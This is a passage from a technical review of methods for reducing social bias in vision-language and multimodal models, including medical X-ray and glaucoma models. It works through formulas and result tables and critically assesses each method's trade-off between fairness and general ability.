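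How much bias M4 misses depends on how closely a model's biases follow its data. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained it. They then measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on those data. In a linear fit, the share of women explained between 57 and 71 per cent of the variation in this difference across words, depending on the test pictures. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models.

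The data therefore predict fairly well which words a model will associate with women, and this supports weights based on data alone. But balancing would not necessarily remove 57 to 71 per cent of the bias, because a correlation between words doesn't measure the effect of changing the data. SigLIP's association bias fell by much less. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, and some may come from indirect links of the kind M4's proxies are meant to break. Any that remains would be visible only in the model's answers, which is why Skew is worth measuring. For race, Girrbach and colleagues' results were inconclusive because too few captions in the data combined the words with people who were not white.

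### Correcting CLIP after training

Most other methods for CLIP leave the training data alone and change the vectors that the finished model produces. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, re-examined several of them and found that they often severely damaged the match between pictures and captions. Most of these methods correct only the pictures' vectors or only the captions', although the two are biased in different ways. In CLIP's image vectors, men were significantly associated with careers. The text vectors had a significant association between gender and science that the image vectors lacked. Removing a bias from only one side moves its vectors away from the matching vectors on the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small additional module that first aligns the two biases and then removes them from both sides, and they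 report that this lowers bias while preserving the match between pictures and captions.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither training nor labelled data. It subtracts the vector for "a photo of a male doctor" from the one for "a photo of a female doctor" to get a direction for gender, then shrinks the part of each picture or text vector that lies along this direction. Removing that part completely would make the vector neutral but also change it the most, so a formula sets how much to shrink it to balance the two effects. The method has a proven limit on the loss of utility. In the paper's experiments, it reduced bias more than earlier methods while preserving performance in classification, retrieval and image generation.

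The guarantee is loose. If the gender part of each unit-length vector has length 0.3, the similarity between a picture and its caption could change by up to 0.61 under the general bound, and matching pairs in CLIP often have a similarity of only about 0.3. The evidence that retrieval still works therefore comes from experiments, as it does for M4.

Removing gender from every vector can worsen searches that depend on it, such as "a male doctor". Balancing the data seems to avoid this problem. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found no significant difference between their balanced CLIP models and models trained on the original data in how well they could tell men from women in photographs.

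## Two comparisons of debiasing methods and their cost in general ability

Methods that debias CLIP have to preserve its ability to match pictures with captions, but debiasing an MLLM can also weaken its ability to follow instructions and solve problems in several steps. Two papers from 2025 measure such losses, though neither weights examples by Skew. One compares fine-tuning with interventions that need less compute, and the other varies how much of the training data deals with bias.

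### Questions that a photograph cannot answer

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) has the same lead author as the study of LAION-400M. The researchers showed 22 open MLLMs 5,000 photographs, half of men and half of women, and asked about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. For example, they asked whether the person could work under pressure. A photograph can't show that, so the best answer is "unsure", which the models could choose instead of "yes" or "no". They also discarded pictures that another model had labelled as showing a job. CMSC's pictures, by contrast, are supposed to show the right answer.

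For each question, Girrbach and colleagues averaged the probability of "yes" separately for pictures of men and pictures of women. They counted the question as biased if a t-test found a significant difference between the two averages (p < 0.001). A model's bias score is its share of biased questions.

Of the 22 models, 21 were biased on more than 60 per cent of the traits. The models tended to associate men with arrogance and moodiness, and women with most of the skills except leading and working under pressure. Gender differences for occupations mostly matched those in the American labour market. The InternVL2 models were among the most capable and also among the most biased; three of them showed gender differences for over 80 per cent of occupations.

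This score counts differences regardless of size. If each photograph supplies one answer and the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points is enough for a question to count as biased. The score can also stay the same when bias falls. If training pulled every probability halfway towards 0.5, the gap between men and women and the spread of the probabilities would both halve, and the t-test would find as many biased questions as before.

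### A loss that trains the model to be undecided

To remove the bias, Girrbach and colleagues trained the models with a loss that is zero when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of one half:

$$L(x, q) = |p(\text{yes} \mid x, q) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no} \mid x, q) - 0.5|$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $q$ the question. Suppose a model is asked whether the person pictured would make a good nurse. For a woman, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.2. For a man, it gives "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.5. The loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for the woman and 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 for the man. If training brought both losses to zero, the model would give the same probabilities for both. The formula doesn't use gender, so training needs no gender labels, and every picture counts equally whatever the model's Skew.

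Equal weights again don't mean equal influence. When the model can answer only "yes" or "no", the loss is 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of "yes". Its gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores has size 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 at p = 0.6 but only 0.02 at p = 0.99. The loss therefore corrects the most confident stereotypes least, whereas cross-entropy has its largest gradient where the model is most wrong.

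The loss also pushes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to one half each, which leaves nothing for "unsure". Girrbach and colleagues chose this target because many models rarely picked "unsure" to begin with, and because they wanted to prevent a shortcut in which the model makes both probabilities small and stops following the instructions. In practice, the trained models spread their probability over all three options. The researchers think that shuffling the order of the options partly taught the models to treat the letters A, B and C as equally likely, whatever they stood for.

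That may also have lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks. Many of these use lettered options, and MME, one of the four in this experiment, asks yes-or-no questions. A model trained to be undecided about such questions could do worse on them even if it understood the pictures as well as before. *Debias It Yourself* (2026), which deals with cognitive biases in text models, similarly suggests that some debiasing methods harm reasoning because they lower bias by making answers vague, which can also leave a model unable to answer ordinary questions.

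### Five methods compared

Girrbach and colleagues tried five methods on five of the models, four of them with this loss:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters in the transformer blocks of the language model. The image encoder stays as it was.
- LoRA trains only small added matrices, as in Cheng and colleagues' test.
- Prompt tuning puts 20 trainable vectors in front of the question and changes nothing else.
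- Pruning removes parts of the network that matter for the bias but not for MME. It estimates the importance of a parameter $w$ as $|w \times \partial L / \partial w|$, once with the equalising loss and once with a loss on MME's questions, and subtracts the first value from the second. The parts with the lowest results go first.
- Written instructions ask the model not to judge people by their gender, race or other physical characteristics. This method involves no training.

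For a layer with weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Girrbach and colleagues set the rank $r$ to 128, while $d$ and $k$ are in the thousands. LoRA can therefore change a layer's output in at most 128 directions. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), who reran these methods for *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, give the number of trained parameters as 302 million for LoRA and 6,980 million for full fine-tuning.

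The next table shows averages over the five models. The bias columns give the percentage of biased questions, measured with traits, skills, occupations and wordings that were not used in training. The other columns give the change in benchmark scores as a percentage of the original score. MMMU consists of university-level exam questions, and SEED-Bench-2 covers a wide range of visual skills.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
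|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 48 | 56 | – | – | – | – |
| Written instructions | 80 | 40 | 41 | −11 | −3 | −11 | −4 |
| Prompt tuning | 14 | 2 | 15 | −59 | −57 | −2 | −22 |
| Pruning, 10% removed | 54 | 40 | 33 | −35 | −17 | −32 | −19 |
| Pruning, 50% removed | 42 | 28 | 31 | −92 | −51 | −58 | −73 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38 | 18 | 29 | −24 | −17 | +23 | −14 |
| LoRA | 56 | 22 | 38 | −10 | −14 | +2 | −5 |

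Prompt tuning reduced bias the most, but it also cut scores on MMBench and MME by more than half. A model that can no longer interpret the question is unlikely to treat men and women differently, so its low bias score is hardly a success. Similarly, the smallest MobileVLM model showed bias on only about 15 per cent of traits without any debiasing, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to its general weakness.

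They conclude that fine-tuning offers the best compromise, with LoRA for cautious debiasing and full fine-tuning for more aggressive debiasing. Full fine-tuning's 23 per cent gain on MMMU is probably noise. The average score rose from 0.26, about what guessing between four options would achieve, to 0.31.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning halved the trait bias in InternVL2-8B and removed almost all of its bias in skills and occupations. It increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five models, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the training was too aggressive for a model with little bias. The measure could also be responsible. If training reduced the spread of a model's answers more than the gap between men and women, the gap would become statistically significant on more questions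 even though it had shrunk.

The ranking of the methods is not very stable either. An, Jang and colleagues combined bias reduction and loss of performance into a single trade-off score, where higher is better. Full fine-tuning scored 1.29 and LoRA 1.30, compared with 1.35 for written instructions and 1.53 for removing 5 per cent of the network. Their own method, which switches off features in the image encoder that respond to particular social groups, scored 1.54 to 1.60. The score depends on how bias is weighted against accuracy, but the rerun suggests that fine-tuning's advantage over gentler methods is uncertain.

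### Why two teams judged LoRA differently

Girrbach and colleagues recommend LoRA for cautious debiasing, while Cheng and colleagues chose full fine-tuning because LoRA had removed less bias from LLaVA-7B. Their measurements agree quite well, however. In Cheng and colleagues' test, LoRA achieved 72 per cent of the reduction in MaxSkew achieved by full fine-tuning on balanced data. In Girrbach and colleagues' test, LoRA achieved 62 per cent of full fine-tuning's reduction for traits, 87 per cent for skills and 67 per cent for occupations.

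The teams disagree mainly because full fine-tuning affected their models' general ability so differently. It reduced the MMBench scores of Girrbach and colleagues' models by an average of 24 per cent, and LoRA avoided more than half of that loss. Cheng and colleagues' LLaVA-7B lost only about 1 per cent on MMBench with full fine-tuning, so there was little loss for LoRA to prevent. They published no benchmark scores for LoRA. They also don't give its rank or learning rate, so a better-tuned version might have removed more bias.

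Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap in side effects. Cheng and colleagues trained their models to answer correctly when the picture shows the answer, which is close to what an MLLM normally does. Girrbach and colleagues trained theirs to be undecided. Cheng and colleagues also trained the image encoder and chose a very low learning rate to protect the benchmark scores. Training length is an unlikely cause, since full fine-tuning took An, Jang and colleagues only 0.02 GPU hours, compared with about 18 hours for a CSD session. Running LoRA and full fine-tuning with both losses on the same model would show how much of the damage comes from the equalising loss.

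### Sharing a training budget between fairness and reasoning

CSD and the equalising loss train a model only on examples meant to remove bias. A developer could instead mix such examples with others that maintain the model's general skills. In *FairReason*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked what the best mixture is when the total amount of training data is fixed.

The first comparison covers three ways of training on about 3,000 questions from two bias benchmarks, BBQ for text and VLBiasBench for images. Some of these questions are ambiguous. For example, a text might mention an old and a young applicant and ask which is forgetful, and the right answer is that one can't tell. Other questions provide the missing information, so a model that always answers "can't tell" would get them wrong.

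Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on the correct answers. For distillation, they learned from step-by-step solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for text and o4-mini for images. The third method was a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, here five, and a simple rule gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

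$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If three of the five answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.22. If all five are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the question has no effect. GRPO therefore concentrates on questions that the model sometimes gets right, regardless of which social group they are about.

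Pan and colleagues trained the text model Qwen3-8B and two MLLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. GRPO gave the best results on both bias benchmarks for all three models. They suggest this is because GRPO gives the model more freedom to reach an unbiased answer in its own way. However, the comparison was not entirely even, because supervised fine-tuning and distillation used LoRA with a rank of only 8, while the settings for GRPO list no LoRA. GRPO may therefore have been able to change the models more.

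The researchers then varied the share of debiasing examples from 0 to 100 per cent and filled the rest with reasoning problems. They tested distillation and GRPO but left out supervised fine-tuning because it works the same way as distillation. The table below gives the GRPO results as the percentage of correct answers, so higher is better for the bias benchmarks too. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are competition problems in text, while Geometry-3K and MathVerse include diagrams. The first three columns of scores are for Qwen3-8B and the last three are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

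| Share of debiasing data | BBQ (bias) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | VLBiasBench (bias) | Geometry-3K | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 71.0 | 43.0 | 78 | 70.0 | 53.2 |
| 5% | 83 | 67.0 | 41.5 | 79 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| 10% | 84 | 63.0 | 40.0 | 80 | 66.0 | 49.0 |
| 20% | 87 | 61.5 | 38.5 | 82 | 63.5 | 47.0 |
| 40% | 86 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 81 | 60.5 | 45.5 |
| 100% | 88 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 83 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

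Pan and colleagues recommend about 20 per cent debiasing data. They report that, with GRPO, this mixture lowered stereotype scores by 10 per cent and kept 88 per cent of the original reasoning accuracy. In the table, raising the share from 0 to 20 per cent improved Qwen3-8B's BBQ score by 5 points and lowered its MATH-500 score by 9.5. Going from 20 to 100 per cent improved BBQ by only 1 more point and lowered MATH-500 by another 9.5. The pattern for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is similar. The first increase improved its VLBiasBench score by 4 points and lowered its MathVerse score by 6.2, while the second improved VLBiasBench by 1 point and lowered MathVerse by 6.0.

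Pan and colleagues' table shows that the decline in reasoning slows once the share of debiasing data passes 20 per cent, although they write that it accelerates. Each additional percentage point of debiasing data lowered the MATH-500 score by about half a point up to that share and by about an eighth of a point beyond it. The argument for stopping near 20 per cent is that the fairness gains almost run out there, while reasoning continues to get worse. The exact optimum is uncertain because the decisive differences on the bias benchmarks are only 1 to 3 points and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

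Distillation produced much the same curve. At a 20 per cent share, it kept about 90 per cent of its reasoning accuracy, slightly more than GRPO, but GRPO scored higher at nearly every share.

The two headline figures also need care. The four reasoning tests give an average close to 88 per cent, but the 10 per cent is harder to reproduce. Relative to the starting values, accuracy rose by 6 per cent on BBQ and 5 per cent on VLBiasBench, and wrong answers fell by 28 and 18 per cent. An increase from 79 to 87 on BBQ would be a rise of about 10 per cent, but 79 is the starting value for distillation, not for GRPO. The reasoning scores also look approximate. The models answered each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems five times, so scores should be multiples of two thirds of a point, but 43.0, 37.0 and 31.0 are not.

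### What a loss of 12 per cent means

A model that keeps 88 per cent of its reasoning accuracy solves about one-eighth fewer problems than before. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 29 to 38.5 per cent, an increase of about a third, which someone using the model for mathematics would probably notice.

Part of the loss, however, comes from having less practice at reasoning, not from conflict between fairness and reasoning. The baseline is evidently a model trained only on reasoning problems, although Pan and colleagues call it the model's original accuracy. With 0 per cent debiasing data, the score on Geometry-3K is 51 with distillation and 70 with GRPO, whereas an untrained model would have a single score. Because the total amount of data was fixed, using 20 per cent of it for debiasing removed a fifth of the reasoning problems. Less practice seems unlikely to explain the whole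 loss, since replacing just 5 per cent of the examples lowered the MATH-500 score by 4 points. Adding debiasing examples without removing any reasoning problems would separate the two causes.

CSD resembles the last row of the table, in which every training example is about bias, yet Cheng and colleagues found that it hardly changed scores on VQAv2, TextVQA and MMBench. These benchmarks mostly require a short answer, such as the colour of a bus or the word on a sign, whereas a mathematical problem requires many steps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

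Suppose that a solution has 20 steps, that all of them must be right, and that errors are independent. If training lowers the reliability of each step from 99 to 98 per cent, accuracy falls by 1 point on one-step questions and by 15 points on the 20-step problems, from 82 to 67 per cent. A drop of about 0.6 per cent per step would be enough to cause a 12 per cent loss on the long problems, and that is close to the half point that Cheng and colleagues treat as negligible. The actual effect may be smaller, because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

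An, Jang and colleagues' results for InternVL2-8B show such a gap between simple and difficult questions. MME has separate scores for perception, such as recognising objects, and for reasoning. At the strength they recommend, their debiasing method lowered the perception score by 2 per cent and the reasoning score by 11 per cent. At full strength, the losses were 5 and 25 per cent. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the recommended strength lowered the perception score by 1 per cent but raised the reasoning score by 13 per cent, though the reasoning score started at less than half of InternVL2-8B's.

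A model that reasons poorly has little reasoning ability to lose, and this may also be true of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Their results are compatible with CSD being harmless, but they are weak evidence of how it would affect a newer model that solves problems in many steps. A low learning rate does not guarantee safety either. Pan and colleagues' GRPO runs used a rate of one millionth, the same as Cheng and colleagues used for Qwen-VL in 2024, although the two kinds of training are too different for a direct comparison.

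Experiments with text models suggest that the loss of general ability depends heavily on the debiasing method. In *BiasFreeBench* (2025), Task Vector, which edits a model's parameters after training, removed more bias than preference training and other alignment methods did, but it reduced general ability. In *Debias It Yourself*, two existing methods achieved low bias only with much worse reasoning. Models that learned to apply specific techniques against cognitive bias, such as revising a biased prompt, became less biased without losing reasoning accuracy. Running a test such as MathVerse before and after training with CSD would show whether it weakens reasoning.

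## Weighting patients by group frequency in medical models

Fairness research in medicine is mostly about unequal accuracy, not stereotypes. A common remedy is inverse-frequency weighting, which assumes that a model does worse for a group because it saw too few of its members. Each patient's loss gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{N}{N_s}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients in the dataset and $N_s$ the number in group $s$. The weights within each group then add up to $N$, so every group has the same total influence on training. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, the formula ignores the label, and unlike CSD it ignores the model's answers. A rare group counts for more even if the model already does well on it.

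### When the largest group does not do best

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) found such a mismatch in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 400,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Several models did worse for White patients, the largest group, than for others, and scores for Black patients were almost always the best. Of the 2,000 test reports, 1,381 are on White patients, 427 on Black, 77 on Asian and 51 on Hispanic patients. At these proportions, inverse-frequency weights would be 1.4 for White patients, 4.7 for Black, 26 for Asian and 39 for Hispanic. A Black patient would count about three times as much as a White one, although the models need the least improvement on Black patients.

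Age showed the same pattern in PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. Patients over 65 are by far its largest age group, but no model performed better on them than on every other age group.

Group size is one of several factors that affect accuracy. Bhosale and colleagues point out that groups also differ in the X-ray machine used, the hospital, the angle of the image and the frequency of diseases. Some groups' X-rays may also be harder to describe, for example because they show several conditions at once. Giving rare groups extra weight does not correct for these differences.

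### Weighting and resampling on chest X-rays

Bhosale and colleagues compared their method with two frequency-based methods, reweighting, which weights patients by the inverse of their group's frequency, and resampling, which makes the groups equal in size. All three versions used the same language model and image encoder and trained for one epoch. The reference is LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model without debiasing.

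The table gives the results on PadChest. BLEU-1 measures how many words a generated report shares with the radiologist's, and RadGraph-F1 compares the findings and their locations. GREEN uses a language model to count clinically significant errors. Higher scores are better. Each gap is the difference in score between the best and worst age groups.

| Training | BLEU-1 | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN | Age gap, BLEU-1 | Age gap, RadGraph-F1 | Age gap, GREEN |
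|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 25.0 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Reweighting | 14.0 | 14.4 | 37.8 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 33.5 |
| Resampling | 23.7 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 32.9 |
| FairLLaVA | 25.1 | 15.7 | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 30.5 |

Reweighting and resampling by group frequency both made the reports worse and widened the age gap on three text measures. Reweighting widened seven of the eight age and sex gaps across those measures and a fourth, and resampling widened six.

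Reweighting cut BLEU-1 by 44 per cent but RadGraph-F1 by only 6 per cent, so it changed the wording of the reports much more than their medical content. One possible reason is that the reports became shorter, since BLEU penalises reports shorter than the radiologist's. Resampling harmed the wording far less, which fits An and colleagues' argument that large loss weights make training steps erratic.

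On MIMIC-CXR, reweighting narrowed the GREEN gaps for race, age and gender, but overall GREEN fell from 35.8 to 24.4. With resampling, overall GREEN fell only to 34.6, but the gap between races nearly doubled, from 8.0 to 15.3.

The researchers who reported these results ran the baselines themselves and wanted to show that a different method works better. They used the same random seed for every method, which is fair, but they don't describe tuning the baselines separately or capping the weights. Reweighting might have done less harm with a cap.

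### How FairLLaVA removes demographic information

FairLLaVA leaves the weights of the patients equal and changes what the model knows about them. A small classifier learns to predict race, age group and gender from the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. Training then changes the language model, through LoRA, so that the classifier's predictions get worse. For a batch of $B$ patients, the penalty is:

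$$L_{DIM} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log \phi(a_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \log \phi(a_i \mid h_j)$$

Here $\phi(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to patient $i$'s true group $a_i$ given that patient's hidden state $h_i$. The second term uses the hidden states of other patients. If the classifier assigns a woman's true gender a probability of 0.9 from her own X-ray and 0.5 from everyone else's, her contribution is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.59. It is zero when her own X-ray is no more informative than another patient's. Training also keeps the ordinary loss on the reports to preserve the model's ability to read X-rays.

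This approach risks forgetting. In another baseline, Bhosale and colleagues trained the classifier first and then froze it, and overall GREEN on MIMIC-CXR dropped to 9.4. FairLLaVA, which trains the classifier and the model together, reached 34.3, slightly below LLaVA-Rad. Its gains on PadChest were small, as the table shows.

### The equity-scaled score

A model can have small gaps because it is bad for everyone. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had smaller GREEN gaps on MIMIC-CXR than LLaVA-Rad for race, age and gender, but its overall GREEN was only 16.1. To account for this, Bhosale and colleagues use an equity-scaled score, which divides the overall score $M_{all}$ by one plus the gap between the best and the worst group:

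$$\text{ES-}M = \frac{M_{all}}{1 + \Delta M}, \qquad \Delta M = \max_a M_a - \min_a M_a$$

The score does not solve the problem. The table shows it calculated for gender on MIMIC-CXR, both with GREEN scores out of 100, as Bhosale and colleagues use them, and with the same GREEN scores out of 1.

| Model | Overall GREEN | Gender gap | Equity-scaled, out of 100 | Equity-scaled, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
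| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 2.29 | 10.9 | 0.350 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 1.80 | 12.3 | 0.337 |
| Reweighting | 24.4 | 0.04 | 23.4 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 0.32 | 12.3 | 0.160 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, reweighting's equity-scaled score is more than twice LLaVA-Rad's. But LLaVA-Rad's GREEN score must be at least 33.5 for both men and women, because neither group's score can be further below the average than the gap between them. With reweighting, neither group's score can be above 24.5. Both groups would therefore be better off with LLaVA-Rad, despite its lower equity-scaled score.

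The ranking also depends on the units. A gap of one point halves the equity-scaled score when scores are out of 100. When they are out of 1, the same gap lowers it by 1 per cent, and LLaVA-Rad ranks first. The units also affect FairLLaVA's main result. Across three attributes and four measures on MIMIC-CXR, FairLLaVA has a higher equity-scaled score than LLaVA-Rad in 9 of 12 cases when scores are out of 100, but in only 1 of 12 when they are out of 1.

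Neither scale is the correct one, because choosing between them means deciding how much overall quality to give up for a smaller gap. Bhosale and colleagues also warn that the score varies a lot by chance, since it depends on the two most extreme groups, and they advise readers to check its confidence interval.

With that caveat, one of their results supports frequency weighting. Weighting patients by gender alone beat the gender-only version of FairLLaVA on all four equity-scaled scores for gender. The test data contain 896 reports on women and 1,104 on men, so if the training data are similar, a woman would count only about 1.2 times as much as a man, which is unlikely to disrupt training.

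### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the others. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) takes the term from moral philosophy, where it is an objection to strict egalitarianism. A strict egalitarian would have to prefer everyone being equally badly off to some people doing better than others. The paper argues that fairness methods in machine learning are strictly egalitarian by default and cause avoidable harm as a result.

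The objection is especially strong in medicine, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another. A recruiter's list, by contrast, has a limited number of top places, so one group's share of them can rise only if another's falls.

Common fairness measures don't rule out levelling down. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that a model that gives every patient the same answer can satisfy them perfectly. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found a less extreme case when it adjusted a model's decision thresholds to equalise error rates between groups. This narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy by a similar amount in every group. Changing thresholds can only trade one kind of error for another, so the easiest way to equalise the groups is to lower the others' performance towards that of the group with the worst trade-off.

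### A glaucoma study in which two patients made the difference

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, report that inverse-frequency weighting reduced a gap in accuracy by 69 per cent. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in pictures of the retina. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. Of the 10,000 patients in their dataset, 90.3 per cent are non-Hispanic, 4.3 per cent are Hispanic, and the other 5.4 per cent are of unknown ethnicity.

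The first, FR-LoRA, adds a penalty on the gap in accuracy to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{FR} = L_{CE} + \lambda\left(\max_s \overline{p}_s - \min_s \overline{p}_s\right)$$

The penalty uses $\overline{p}_s$, the average probability the model gives to the correct answer in group $s$, instead of accuracy, which jumps when an answer flips from wrong to right and so has no useful gradient. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

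GR-LoRA multiplies each group's average loss by its inverse-frequency weight, up to a limit of 10:

$$L_{GR} = \sum_s \min\left(\frac{N}{N_s},\, 10\right) L_s$$

Without the cap, the weight would be 23 for Hispanic patients and 19 for those of unknown ethnicity, and Gu and colleagues saw the loss jump to 30 times its usual level. Over the whole dataset, even the capped formula would give these two small groups 95 per cent of the total weight. But training processed two patients at a time, and if the averages are taken within each pair, a small group contributes only when one of its members appears, and the three groups then have roughly equal influence.

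Hybrid-LoRA combines the weights with the penalty. Readers can use the published percentages to calculate how many of the 2,000 test patients each model diagnosed correctly.

| Training | Overall accuracy (%) | Non-Hispanic (of 1,816) | Hispanic (of 76) | Unknown (of 108) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 53.50 | 970 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 |
| FR-LoRA, λ = 0.5 | 53.55 | 971 | 44 | 56 | 6.04 |
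| GR-LoRA | 53.15 | 965 | 41 | 57 | 1.17 |
| Hybrid-LoRA | 53.45 | 969 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 |

GR-LoRA's smaller gap is a case of levelling down. The weighting gave extra influence to Hispanic patients, who already had the highest accuracy under ordinary training. The gap narrowed because the model got two more of them wrong. It also got five more non-Hispanic patients wrong, and no group improved.

The differences are too small to support any conclusion about the methods. With test groups of this size, a model equally accurate for everyone would show an average gap of about 7 points by chance, more than any gap in the table. Chance would also explain why the penalty seemed to work at strengths of 0.1 and 1.0, with gaps of about 2 points, but not at 0.5. Gu and colleagues suspect that a strength of 0.5 favoured Hispanic patients too strongly, but a different result for one patient in each small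 group would account for the difference between its gap and that of ordinary training. They also trained each model only once.

The result for race was more promising. Hybrid-LoRA lowered the gap between racial groups from 4.36 to 1.74 points. These groups are larger, but chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 5 points.

A more basic problem is that 53 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question is barely better than chance. At that level, equal accuracy across groups is easy to achieve and of little use to patients.

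### FairCLIP and its reproduction

An earlier attempt to make glaucoma detection fairer had more influence. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FairCLIP*, released Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 patients with retinal pictures and doctors' notes, and added a fairness term to CLIP's loss:

$$L_{FairCLIP} = L_{CLIP} + \lambda \sum_{a} d(D, D_a)$$

$D$ is the distribution of similarity scores between each patient's pictures and notes for all patients in a batch, and $D_a$ is the distribution for group $a$. The Sinkhorn distance $d$ measures roughly how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. FairCLIP thus pushes the model to match pictures with notes equally well for every group, without giving any patient a fixed weight.

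Luo and colleagues reported that CLIP favoured Asian, male, non-Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients, and that FairCLIP improved both fairness and performance. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*. They confirmed that CLIP was biased and found weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset reduces the bias. They found no support for the claim that FairCLIP improves on ordinary fine-tuning.

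The fairness term reduced the distances between the groups' distributions, as intended, but this did not lead to fairer or better diagnoses. A model trained to be fair on one attribute did not necessarily do best on that attribute. The official code also differed from the paper, for example in how it calculated the similarity scores, and it used the test data to choose the best version of each model, which can inflate the results. Bakker and colleagues wrote a version that follows the paper, but it brought no consistent improvement. A test on faces from FairFace showed no clear benefit either.

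The results for patients' preferred language show how misleading a single fairness measure can be. FairCLIP reduced the gap in equalized odds, which compares how often the model detects glaucoma and how often it raises false alarms in each group, from 17.4 to 9.3 points. The AUC fell for every group. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it, so 50 per cent is guessing.)

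| Preferred language | AUC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUC, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3 | 64.4 |
| Spanish | 62.8 | 50.9 |
| Other | 62.0 | 56.2 |

The model's accuracy for Spanish speakers dropped to the level of guessing and fell further behind its accuracy for English speakers, even though the gap in equalized odds narrowed. Only 1.7 per cent of the patients prefer Spanish, about 34 in the test set, so the results for them are uncertain. The gap in equalized odds also varied so much between the three training runs that its narrowing may be due to chance.

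Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) reran FairCLIP in *FairEnc* and got a similar result for race. Compared with CLIP, FairCLIP reduced the difference between groups in how often the model diagnosed glaucoma from 9.7 to 5.5 points, but AUC also fell, from 73.4 to 70.4 for Asian patients, from 70.2 to 69.5 for Black patients and from 67.0 to 64.6 for White patients. White patients make up 77 per cent of this dataset and had the lowest AUC with both models, so inverse-frequency weights would have favoured the wrong groups here too.

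A method can narrow the gap between groups without lowering any group's AUC. Elhabebe and colleagues' own method trains on clinical notes in which a language model has removed or randomised the demographic details, and it also removes such information from the image features. It lowered the racial gap to 3.2 points and raised the AUC of all three groups, to between 73 and 77. They also report the AUC of the worst-off group, which cannot be improved by lowering the AUC of the other groups. On a new set of images from Egypt, however, their method narrowed the gap between age groups compared with CLIP but lowered every age group's AUC by 3 to 7 points.

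## Weighting patients by group size and measured performance in reinforcement learning

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on group size, so they can give extra influence to a small group for which the model is already the most accurate. *FairGRPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, October 2025; later renamed EQPO) uses the model's current accuracy for each group as well as group size. The method trains medical MLLMs by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

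### How GRPO scores answers

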